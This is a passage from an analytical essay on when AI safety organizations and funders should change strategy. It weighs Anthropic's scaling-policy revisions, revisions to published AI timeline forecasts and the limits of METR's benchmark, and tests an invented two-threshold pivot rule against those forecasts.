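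The same revision changed how often Anthropic tested its models. A model now needed a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of post-training improvements, a rule that combines an event trigger with a fixed schedule. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic had found that this left teams too little time to test thoroughly.

A more awkward revision came in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one hardly affected that danger. The argument may be correct, but a company that found the standard too hard to meet would also have had a reason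 to narrow it, and the timing makes it difficult for outsiders to rule out that explanation.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to define a trigger before there is evidence. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised it in April and July 2026. The July version is met if either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice their earlier rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. At that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, so if AI training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, it would become 81 times more effective.

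In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other obstacles slowed it down, leaving overall progress constant. It reasoned that the trend might simply continue. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a document on its newest model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, and the policy allows the company to rely on what it expects.

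Strong security takes a long time to build, so it makes sense to act on a prediction rather than wait. But outsiders can't check a forecast by repeating a test, as they can with an existing model, so a trigger that depends on the company's own forecast relies on judgment more than it appears to.

### A pledge dropped and a pause without one

The February 2026 rewrite also removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a change from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve,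 citing a report by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

Seven months later, in September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies should, after all, improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since roughly that summer. In November, he proposed laws to control the pace and described Anthropic's first steps as voluntary (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*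 that it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would be a much larger pivot, and the condition for it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

### Written triggers or judgment

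People who favor written triggers argue that they make organizations prepare. Anthropic's experience supports this. Anthropic says its old policy made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, and that it developed better filters for dangerous content in order to comply. The requirement gave its engineers a deadline, which a vague intention to be careful would not have done.

Written triggers also make it harder to rationalize a convenient decision, or at least make the rationalization easier for others to notice. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, journalists and critics could compare the old text with the new. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. One employee, writing in a personal capacity,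 replied that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A critic answered that the policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated plainly if it depended on competitors. 80,000 Hours never published a threshold, so people can't argue about whether it broke one.

One argument for judgment is that important evidence can be of a kind nobody foresaw. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, AI models were essentially chat programs, and within two and a half years they were using computers and carrying out long tasks on their own. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving changed their forecast partly because of AI companies' revenue and their own use of AI, which a rule based on benchmark scores would have left out. Anthropic similarly found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid", and that tests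 chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early.

Judgment can also be faster than a threshold rule. Coefficient Giving cut the number of approvals a typical grant needs, and approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. A funder that had to wait for a forecast to cross a threshold could have missed that opportunity. Speed matters more for single grants than for pivots, because a pivot takes months to carry out and a few weeks of review add little.

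Anthropic's pause in November is good evidence for relying on judgment, since the company became more cautious without a fixed rule requiring it. But the same freedom had let it drop a commitment in February, and it could end a voluntary pause just as easily. This matters more when other people need to rely on the decision. A funder with many separate grants can correct its mistakes gradually and may need few written triggers. An organization whose staff, partners or critics have to plan around its promises has more reason to write them down.

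The revisions to Anthropic's policy suggest that a pivot rule also needs a rule for changing it. An organization could record every change and the reason for it, as Anthropic does, and delay any change that makes the rule less demanding until after the next scheduled review. The organization could still respond to unforeseen evidence, but it couldn't relax a threshold in the month it expected to cross it.

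## A draft pivot rule tried on published AI forecasts

An organization can try a pivot rule on old forecasts before relying on it. The rule in the table is an invented example, and its numbers are judgments, not results from a study. It has two versions, one for a 20-person AI safety organization that runs a four-year training program and one for a funder.

| Clause | Organization of 20 people | Funder |
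|---|---|---|
| Signal | Years left until one named forecaster's median date for full automation of coding | Years left until the average of two forecasters' median dates |
| Source | The AI Futures Project's updates | The same |
| On threshold | 3 years or less | The same |
| Off threshold | 5 years or more | The same |
| Persistence condition | Two updates in a row past the threshold | The same |
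| Minimum stay | 12 months | 6 months |
| After one update past the on threshold | Make no new commitments longer than two years, and have two people plan the new work | Approve no new long-timeline grants longer than two years |
| After two updates | Move eight people to short-timeline work | Raise the short-timeline share of new grants from 30% to 50% |
| Six months later, unless the signal has reached the off threshold | Move six more people | Raise the share to 70% |
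| Override | The board can stop a step by a two-thirds vote within 30 days, with written reasons | The board can do so by a simple majority, after hearing from an outside adviser |
| Expiry | 24 months after adoption | 12 months after adoption |

If the signal passes the off threshold at two updates in a row and the minimum stay is over, the organization or funder takes the same steps in reverse.

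### Why these numbers

Full automation of coding is a fairly concrete milestone, and it would probably come before AI takes over the rest of AI research. It doesn't measure danger directly, but the AI Futures Project has published dated forecasts of it, which few groups have done for any milestone.

The thresholds are based on how long the work takes. Moving most of the staff takes about a year, so a pivot with three years left allows about two years of useful short-timeline work. A four-year training program started then would finish a year too late. The off threshold of five years allows one year to rebuild the program and four to run it.

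The persistence condition counts updates rather than months because rereading an old forecast adds no evidence. While the organization waits for a second update, it makes cheap preparations. Six of the 20 people stay on the old work permanently, so the organization keeps enough knowledge to rebuild it.

The steps go ahead by default, so if the board does nothing, it has in effect decided to take them. The expiry date forces the board to check whether the milestone, source and thresholds still make sense.

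The funder can change its new grants without reassigning anyone, so it has a shorter minimum stay and an easier override. It uses two forecasters because many organizations depend on its money, and one person's change of mind shouldn't affect them all. It honors its existing grants, so its total spending changes more slowly than the percentages do.

### The forecasts

The test starts with the forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI could become superhuman within a few years. The milestone then was a "superhuman coder", which the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as a system that would match a leading AI company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and had 30 copies each.

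In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its main milestone to the "automated coder", a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group describes the superhuman coder as somewhat stronger.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives Eli Lifland's original median as 2030. A comment in the forum discussion *Comments on AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's as early 2028. In the table, a year without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in the forecasters' own records.

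| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Years left | Lifland's median | Years left | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Early 2028 | 2.9 | 2030 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 3.9 | Mid-2032 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | 2.2 | Mid-2030 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| August 2026 | About early 2028 | 1.5 | About early 2030 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The April 2026 update gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, not mid-2032, but this doesn't affect the test. The August dates are approximate because the update describes the change only as slight, without giving a figure. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site, one of the three methods behind Kokotajlo's August forecast, which had about half the total weight, gave a median of October 2027.

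The April 2025 figures are for a more capable system than the later ones. Both forecasters would presumably have given an earlier date for an automated coder in April, so their forecasts lengthened in 2025 by more than the table shows.

Much of that lengthening came from repairs to the forecasting model. The December post reports that the repairs changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's settings, the new model put the same milestone about five years later than the old one did. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up its own development before coding was fully automated. The old model did not account for research getting harder as the easy improvements run out, and it contained a programming error.

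### How often each rule would have switched

Suppose that the organization was doing long-timeline work before April 2025 and that it read the signal only at each update.

| Signal | One threshold, at 3 years | Two thresholds, at 3 and 5 years | Two thresholds with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 3 switches: on in April 2025, off in December 2025, on in April 2026 | 1 switch: on in April 2025 | 1 switch: on in August 2026 |
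| Lifland | None | None | None |
| Average of the two | 1 switch: on in August 2026 | 1 switch: on in August 2026 | None so far |

With Kokotajlo's forecasts, the gap between the two thresholds prevents a December 2025 pivot back that the organization would have reversed four months later. A single threshold with a 12-month minimum stay would also have prevented it.

Alongside the December forecast, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected to update in that direction within a few months. A calibrated forecaster doesn't expect to revise a forecast in a particular direction, so his published median was not quite his best guess. An organization that switched strategy in December would have acted on a number he expected to revise.

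The persistence condition delays the pivot by 16 months. Under the full draft rule, the organization would have stopped making long commitments in April 2025, lifted that restriction in December, and imposed it again in April 2026. Eight people would have moved after the August update and six more in February 2027, about a year before Kokotajlo's median date. If his forecast is right, the organization waited too long, leaving little time for the new work to be useful. If Lifland's is right, it moved early but still has about three years to use the results.

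The gap may also be too narrow. Kokotajlo's three revisions imply a volatility of about two years per year, twice the figure used earlier to calculate how often a forecast reverses during a pivot. At that rate, a forecast that has just triggered a pivot has about a one in three chance of reaching the opposite threshold within the year it takes to move the staff. This is a very rough estimate, because there are only three revisions and the milestone changed partway through.

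Changing course also took work for the forecasters themselves. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that median had moved later by the time they published. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they left the dates mostly alone.

Changing a published forecast can also reduce readers' trust. After the December update, a reader told the AI Futures Project that a delay from 2027 to 2031 had reduced their confidence in its forecasting. Kokotajlo pointed out to another reader that the forecasters' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. An organization that announced every pivot would have to answer similar complaints, including from people who had misunderstood the original plan.

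### Choosing a forecaster amounts to choosing a threshold

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and saw much of the same evidence. Their forecasts also moved in the same direction at every update. But under all three rules, an organization that used Kokotajlo's forecasts would have pivoted, and one that used Lifland's would have kept its strategy.

The difference comes from the level of the forecasts, not from how they moved. With Kokotajlo's forecasts, a single threshold between 2.9 and 3.9 years produces three switches, and a threshold at any other level produces at most one. The same is true of Lifland's forecasts, except that the range that produces three switches is 5.2 to 6.5 years. An organization that followed Lifland with thresholds of 5.5 and 7.5 years would have pivoted once, in April 2025, just like one that followed Kokotajlo with thresholds of 3 and 5 years.

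Including other forecasters would have widened the range. The April 2025 forecasts also included medians of 2028 from Nikola Jurkovic and 2033 from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, so the signal on the same day was anywhere from about three years to about eight, depending on the forecaster. In September 2026, a reader of the August update noted that the Metaculus median for AGI, a later milestone, was February 2033, more than six years away.

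Some of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland comes from small differences in how they read the same trend. Both rely heavily on the *time horizon* of AI models, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human professional. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought it was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5 months. According to the AI Futures Project, using the slower rate in Kokotajlo's forecasting model moves its date from June to October 2028.

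Other assumptions matter far more. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, the research group that measures time horizons, presents a model with 8 parameters in place of the AI Futures Project's 33. It points out that one parameter in the larger model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last, can move the forecast date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A two-year gap is too small to absorb that 21-year difference.

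A single forecaster's uncertainty can also flip the signal. In August 2026 the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates for a simple version of it were:

- AI now makes these programmers 2 times as fast, so the speedup above normal is 1.
- This extra speedup doubles every 5 months.
- An automated coder corresponds to programmers who are 20 times as fast, so the extra speedup has to reach 19.

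Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But Kokotajlo considers 1.04 times normal roughly the lowest plausible present speed. Starting from 0.04 instead of 1 takes 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months, which moves the date to spring 2030. The signal is 1.8 years in the first case and 3.7 in the second, and the "on" threshold lies between them.

People also find it hard to state their own forecasts consistently. In the discussion of the April update, one forecaster wrote that their date for superhuman coding was closer to Kokotajlo's than to Lifland's. After checking their numbers, they corrected this to say they were close to Lifland, and admitted that their views weren't very stable.

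Averaging several forecasters' predictions would reduce this kind of noise, but two people who share a model are a poor sample. The 20-person organization would do better to adopt the funder's signal and add forecasters from outside the AI Futures Project. It should choose them before looking at their current predictions. Otherwise, the staff who want a pivot could pick a forecaster whose prediction would trigger one.

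### What four readings can show

The test shows how the rule behaves on a forecast that lengthens and then shortens again, but not whether the rule is good. That depends on when coding is fully automated and how much the organization would have achieved under each strategy. An organization that switched three times might even have done best, if the short periods of work happened to be the right ones.

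The readings are only weak evidence that two thresholds work better than one. If Kokotajlo's first median had been mid-2028 instead of early 2028, the signal in April 2025 would have been 3.2 years, and both the single threshold and the pair would have switched once, in April 2026. The apparent advantage therefore depends on a few months' difference in one forecast, which comes from a forum comment and refers to the older milestone.

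The thresholds also come from someone who could already see the forecasts, which makes it easy to choose a gap that works. In this series, any off threshold above 3.9 years would have been enough. A fairer test would fix the rule today and apply it to forecast updates over the next few years. Adding more forecasters would help less, because they react to much of the same news.

### How opinion reversed

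The round trip in these forecasts was part of a wider shift in opinion. Over 2025, many forecasters had come to expect advanced AI to arrive later than they previously thought. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, set out to explain this change in a review he recorded in January 2026 and published in February. By then opinion had already turned. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), a review recorded in early July and published in August, he calls the earlier review perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

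The turning point was a new generation of coding agents, AI systems that program on their own. In October 2025 the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed such agents as "slop". Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession.

In January, Wiblin thought fully automated AI research would be shocking in 2027, imaginable in 2028, and plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved each date about a year earlier, though he still saw a real chance that full automation would take until the mid-2030s.

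Some of this reversal was a response to real news. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, and AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than almost anyone expected. He had also changed his mind about an argument for longer timelines. In January he had thought AI models were improving largely by using more computing power on each question, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. Redwood Research later found that the cost of completing a task with AI had stayed at about 3% of what a person would be paid to do it.

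The trends in other measures had hardly changed. The time horizon of AI models kept doubling every four months, as Wiblin had expected. An index of AI performance on 40 benchmarks had been rising at its faster pace since September 2024, including during the months when opinion was most pessimistic. Wiblin notes that moods about AI have swung since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology.

An organization that returned to long-timeline work after the February review would have had reason to regret it by the summer. The persistence condition guards against this mistake by requiring a second update before any change in strategy. But it would have delayed a response to the coding agents just as much, and Wiblin thinks those were a real advance.

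### Years left or a calendar date

A forecast can cross the on threshold without any revision, because the years left shrink as time passes. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Over that period the years left fell from about 4.5 to 2.5, crossing the threshold of three in mid-2024.

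The rest of his AGI series is a second test of the thresholds. The signal rose to 3.4 years in February 2025, when he moved his median to 2028, and to 4.9 in January 2026. By August 2026 it had fallen to 2.2. A single threshold at three years would have produced three switches here too, while the two thresholds together would have produced one, in mid-2024. But the signal came within about five weeks of the off threshold, so luck did as much as the design to prevent two more switches.

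The funder's average signal crossed its threshold in the same way. In April 2026 the two medians averaged mid-2029, so the signal would have been below three years in August even if neither forecast had changed.

A rule based on calendar dates avoids this drift. Suppose that in April 2025 the organization had fixed its thresholds as dates, so that it would pivot if the median was April 2028 or earlier and pivot back if it was April 2030 or later. With Kokotajlo's forecasts, the two-threshold rule would still have switched once, in April 2025. With the persistence condition, it wouldn't have switched at all so far, because his April 2026 median of mid-2028 was slightly later than the April 2028 threshold.

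However, a fixed date becomes less useful as it approaches. By January 2028, the organization would pivot to short-timeline work only if the median was at most three months away, even though moving the staff would take a year. Whether the training program's students will finish in time depends on the years left. If three years is too short for the program, it is too short whether the forecast moved or time passed.

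An unchanged median can also reflect new evidence, because the median date should move later as time passes without the event. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance of its arriving after 2085. If mid-2027 comes without an automated coder and he learns nothing else, he should rule out the earliest 10% of his distribution, so his new median is the old 55th percentile. A smooth curve through his three figures puts that at around early 2034. The median would then be about 6.5 years away, the same as when he made the forecast.

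His median would stay at mid-2032 only if he saw enough progress to cancel out this delay. So a forecaster whose date holds steady for two years has been seeing evidence that AI is on schedule, and an organization is right to respond as the date gets closer.

The same calculation shows that medians can be unstable. Only 5 percentage points of Lifland's probability lie between mid-2032 and early 2034, so a small change of opinion can move his median by more than a year. A probability for a fixed period, such as the chance of an automated coder within three years, would be more stable, but forecasters would have to publish it regularly for a rule to use it.

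Measuring the thresholds in years left also makes a pivot harder to reverse as time passes. On the day of a pivot in April 2025, a median of April 2030 would have met the off threshold. By August 2026, the median would have had to be August 2031. This suits an organization whose old work needs a full five years, but the board should know that an unchanged median counts in favor of the new strategy.

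The draft rule should therefore keep years left as its signal and record the forecast's calendar date beside it. If the signal crosses the on threshold while the date has stayed the same or moved later, the passage of time caused the crossing, and the board could have predicted it. For example, Lifland's April median of mid-2030 would be three years away in mid-2027 without any revision. An organization that followed his forecast could start planning its new work in 2026 and recruit for it early in 2027, instead of waiting for the crossing and then taking another year to change course.

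## Where the analogy fails

A thermostat switches thousands of times, its sensor keeps the same scale from year to year, and publishing its settings doesn't change how the room behaves. An AI safety organization can't rely on any of these conditions, so it has to adapt parts of the theory before using them.

### One or two pivots instead of thousands

Unlike an engineer adjusting an alarm, an organization makes too few pivots to learn much from its mistakes. Suppose it wants to know whether 10% or 30% of its pivots are false alarms, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. Wald's sequential test would need about 23 pivots on average if the true rate is 10%, and about 17 if it is 30%. At one pivot every three years, the test would take 50 to 70 years, and someone would also have to work out which pivots had been mistakes.

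The organization can still choose its thresholds by comparing expected gains and losses, which makes as much sense for one decision as for many. But if it has misjudged the cost of switching or the volatility of the forecast, it will probably never discover the error from its own pivots.

It can test the forecasts instead, since some of their predictions can be checked much sooner. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews Cotra's predictions from January 14 of that year about the time horizons METR would measure at a 50% success rate. The record was then about five hours. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

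An organization that relied on Cotra's forecasts would have learned something about their accuracy in seven weeks. Ten forecasters who each made four such predictions a year would provide 40 tests a year. But success over one year doesn't guarantee success over ten, and the 40 tests would be far from independent.

### Forecasters who share their evidence

Averaging forecasts reduces error only if the forecasters make different mistakes. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

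*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 give only as much information as 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the error they all share doesn't cancel out.

| Correlation between errors | Five forecasters are worth | Any number of forecasters is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

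The mistake is more serious for an organization that adds up evidence. Suppose it treats five such readings each quarter as independent and runs Wald's test with boundaries of ±2.94. It will overcount the evidence by a factor of 4.2, so when its sum reaches 2.94, the correct sum is only 0.7. It will believe the evidence favors the fast path by 19 to 1, when the correct ratio is 2 to 1.

Nobody can yet measure how correlated the errors in AI timeline forecasts are, because the errors will be unknown until advanced AI arrives. Agreement alone doesn't prove that forecasters share errors, since accurate forecasters would also agree. But many forecasters clearly use the same evidence. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR's timelines model is a simplified version of the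 AI Futures Project's model.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind all err in the same direction. At a success rate of 80%, time horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also answers several objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. Cotra's forecast, which extrapolated METR's trend, erred in the opposite direction because the trend sped up. In either case, averaging more forecasts extrapolated from the same graph wouldn't have exposed the error.

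The organization should choose forecasters who rely on different evidence. One might extrapolate from benchmarks, and another from how much companies spend on AI and what they use it for. Two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 1.5 independent forecasters, which is more than five provide if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Correlation also weakens a persistence condition. If two successive updates come from the same forecaster and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second adds only about a tenth as much information as an independent forecast would.

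### Instruments that change or reach their limit

A thermometer that stops at 100 °F can't trigger a switch at 110 °F, and METR's measure of AI capability reached a similar limit in 2026. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. Since May 8, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By July, according to Wiblin, the best models had effectively reached the top of the scale.

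METR fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where that crossing is. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With time horizons doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

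Near the limit, small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives several examples:

- Correcting a statistical mistake in March lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7.
- Pretending that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes cut its estimate from 12 hours to 9.

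The last result occurs because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length even though the model has improved. An organization with a threshold at 10 hours would have recorded the improved model as below it.

Equal distances on the scale may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. If so, a gap between two capability thresholds has no fixed meaning, unlike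 the 0.6 V gap in a Schmitt trigger.

One remedy is to track how fast the measure rises instead of its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks. Plausible errors could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the alternative analyses changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If the time horizon doubles every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in its level moves the date at which a model crosses a threshold by only about five months.

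The rate is only a partial solution, because it still depends on which tasks are in the set, and Fithian's result implies that some doublings are easier than others. The rate also can't be measured once models have reached the limit.

When somebody replaces an instrument, the organization needs scores for the same models on both the old and new versions. METR's January update provided these by testing models on the new tasks that had already been tested on the old ones. If the same models score 30% higher on the new tasks, the organization can raise its threshold by 30%. Without scores from both versions, the old threshold should lapse until the board sets a new one.

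Some of the newer instruments use different units. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers gave the designs grades that nobody can convert into hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models' designs were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

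METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to measure how much a model speeds up researchers. People had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The study compares two AI models, so it doesn't give the speedup over working without AI.

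The most informative evidence may not be public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. An outside organization can use METR's conclusion, but it can't set a threshold on the redacted numbers.

These problems favor using a forecast as the signal, as the draft rule does. A forecaster can replace a benchmark that has reached its limit with other evidence and still give the forecast in years. The choice of replacement can still change the forecast date, so whenever a forecaster replaces a benchmark, the board should ask for one forecast based on the old evidence and one based on the new.

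### Mistakes that cost different amounts

Changing from short-timeline to long-timeline plans seems easier than the reverse, but the simple formula for the gap treats the two strategies alike. An organization doing short-timeline work can start a training program later if advanced AI turns out to be far away. If the organization is still training people when advanced AI arrives, it will be too late to build the monitoring tools.

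Suppose a year on the wrong strategy does three times as much harm if AI arrives soon as if it arrives late. The two strategies are then equally good when the chance of short timelines is 25%, because 25% × 3 equals 75% × 1. In the earlier example, where they were equally good at 50%, the organization pivoted at 66% and pivoted back at 34%. With a gap of the same width, those thresholds fall to 41% and 9%, so the organization should start short-timeline work sooner and be slower to leave it.

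This argument is weaker when long-timeline work can't be hurried. Consider a four-year training program that starts three years late because the organization was doing short-timeline work:

| Advanced AI arrives in | Years of work after training, if the program starts now | If it starts three years late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 11 | 8 | 27% |
| 10 years | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 8 years | 4 | 1 | 75% |
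| 7 years | 3 | 0 | 100% |

Waiting does little harm only if advanced AI is a long way off. An organization that thinks it will arrive in either three or eight years should have thresholds closer to the original 66% and 34%.

An irreversible pivot needs stronger evidence than a reversible one. In the original example, if the organization discounts the future at 25% a year because today's strategy will matter less over time, a reversible pivot is worthwhile at about 67% and an irreversible one at about 74%.

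These two adjustments move the "on" threshold in opposite directions, so an organization needs to know which applies to it. If its program could survive a few years with a small staff, as intended under the draft rule, the lower thresholds make sense.

### Which timelines to act on

The factor of three is the most important number in that calculation, and people disagree about it. *Leverage* is the amount of good that a given effort does in a particular scenario. The usual argument that leverage is higher on short timelines is that fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and we can better predict which companies and methods will matter.

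Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that this leaves out several advantages of longer timelines. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For example, if the effective altruism community keeps growing at its historical rate of 10% to 25% a year, it will be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

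Forethought, a research organization, also points out that preventing AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of its researchers estimated the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as a dictatorship or a ruinous war, and of people ending up with good values. One put the value of the future at 0.21 for the 2027 scenario (0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50) and 0.27 for 2035. The other put it at 0.044 and 0.068. To do the same amount of good, effort aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more than effort aimed at 2035 by the first researcher's estimates, and by 54% more by the second's.

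Forethought's conclusions depend on who is acting. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now probably have the most leverage if timelines are short. Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend very large sums well by 2027. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should focus on timelines of ten years or more. Forethought stresses that these are rough estimates, and that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have favored short timelines.

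A calculation from June 2026 favors short timelines much more strongly. It starts from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough figures for when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which may be years after AI automates AI research. The weights for leverage are crudely adapted from answers to a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
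|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The two analyses disagree less than they seem to. Forethought leaves out how likely each scenario is, while the June figures combine timing with leverage. If the survey answers didn't account for the value of the future, multiplying by Forethought's estimates lowers the share before 2029 from 44% to between 35% and 40%. The weight of 3 matters much more, because the share would fall to 20% if effort before 2029 had the same leverage as effort in the next two periods.

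A pivot rule should therefore account for leverage as well as probability. Forethought's distinction also counts against the draft rule, which gives the funder and the 20-person organization the same thresholds. If funders have less leverage on short timelines than people who do the work themselves, the funder should require a higher probability of short timelines before it pivots. Its "on" threshold, measured in years left, might be two years instead of three.

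### Choices between all and nothing

A funder that can move money gradually, as Coefficient Giving can between its teams, may not need to pivot at all.

Suppose returns diminish so that each doubling of the budget for one kind of work adds the same amount of good. If leverage is equal, the best share for short-timeline work is the probability of short timelines. When that probability rises from 50% to 60%, the funder should move a tenth of its total budget, and there is no threshold at which it should suddenly move the rest.

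Delay also does little harm here. A funder that keeps its split at 50/50 when the probability has reached 60% loses as much as it would from a 2% budget cut. If moving money has a cost, the funder can leave small differences alone, like the trader in Martin and Schöneborn's model. A good rule for a funder would then set a target share and a buffer around it instead of an on threshold and an off threshold.

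Two thresholds still suit cases where mixed strategies work badly, either because effort can't be divided or because one part of the strategy undermines another. If a monitoring tool needs 12 engineers to be useful and a training program needs 12 teachers and organizers, an organization of 20 that splits its staff evenly will have neither. One person can't take a full-time policy job and a full-time master's degree in the same year. An organization that tells lawmakers to prepare for advanced AI within two years will also have trouble persuading them to fund a 15-year research institute.

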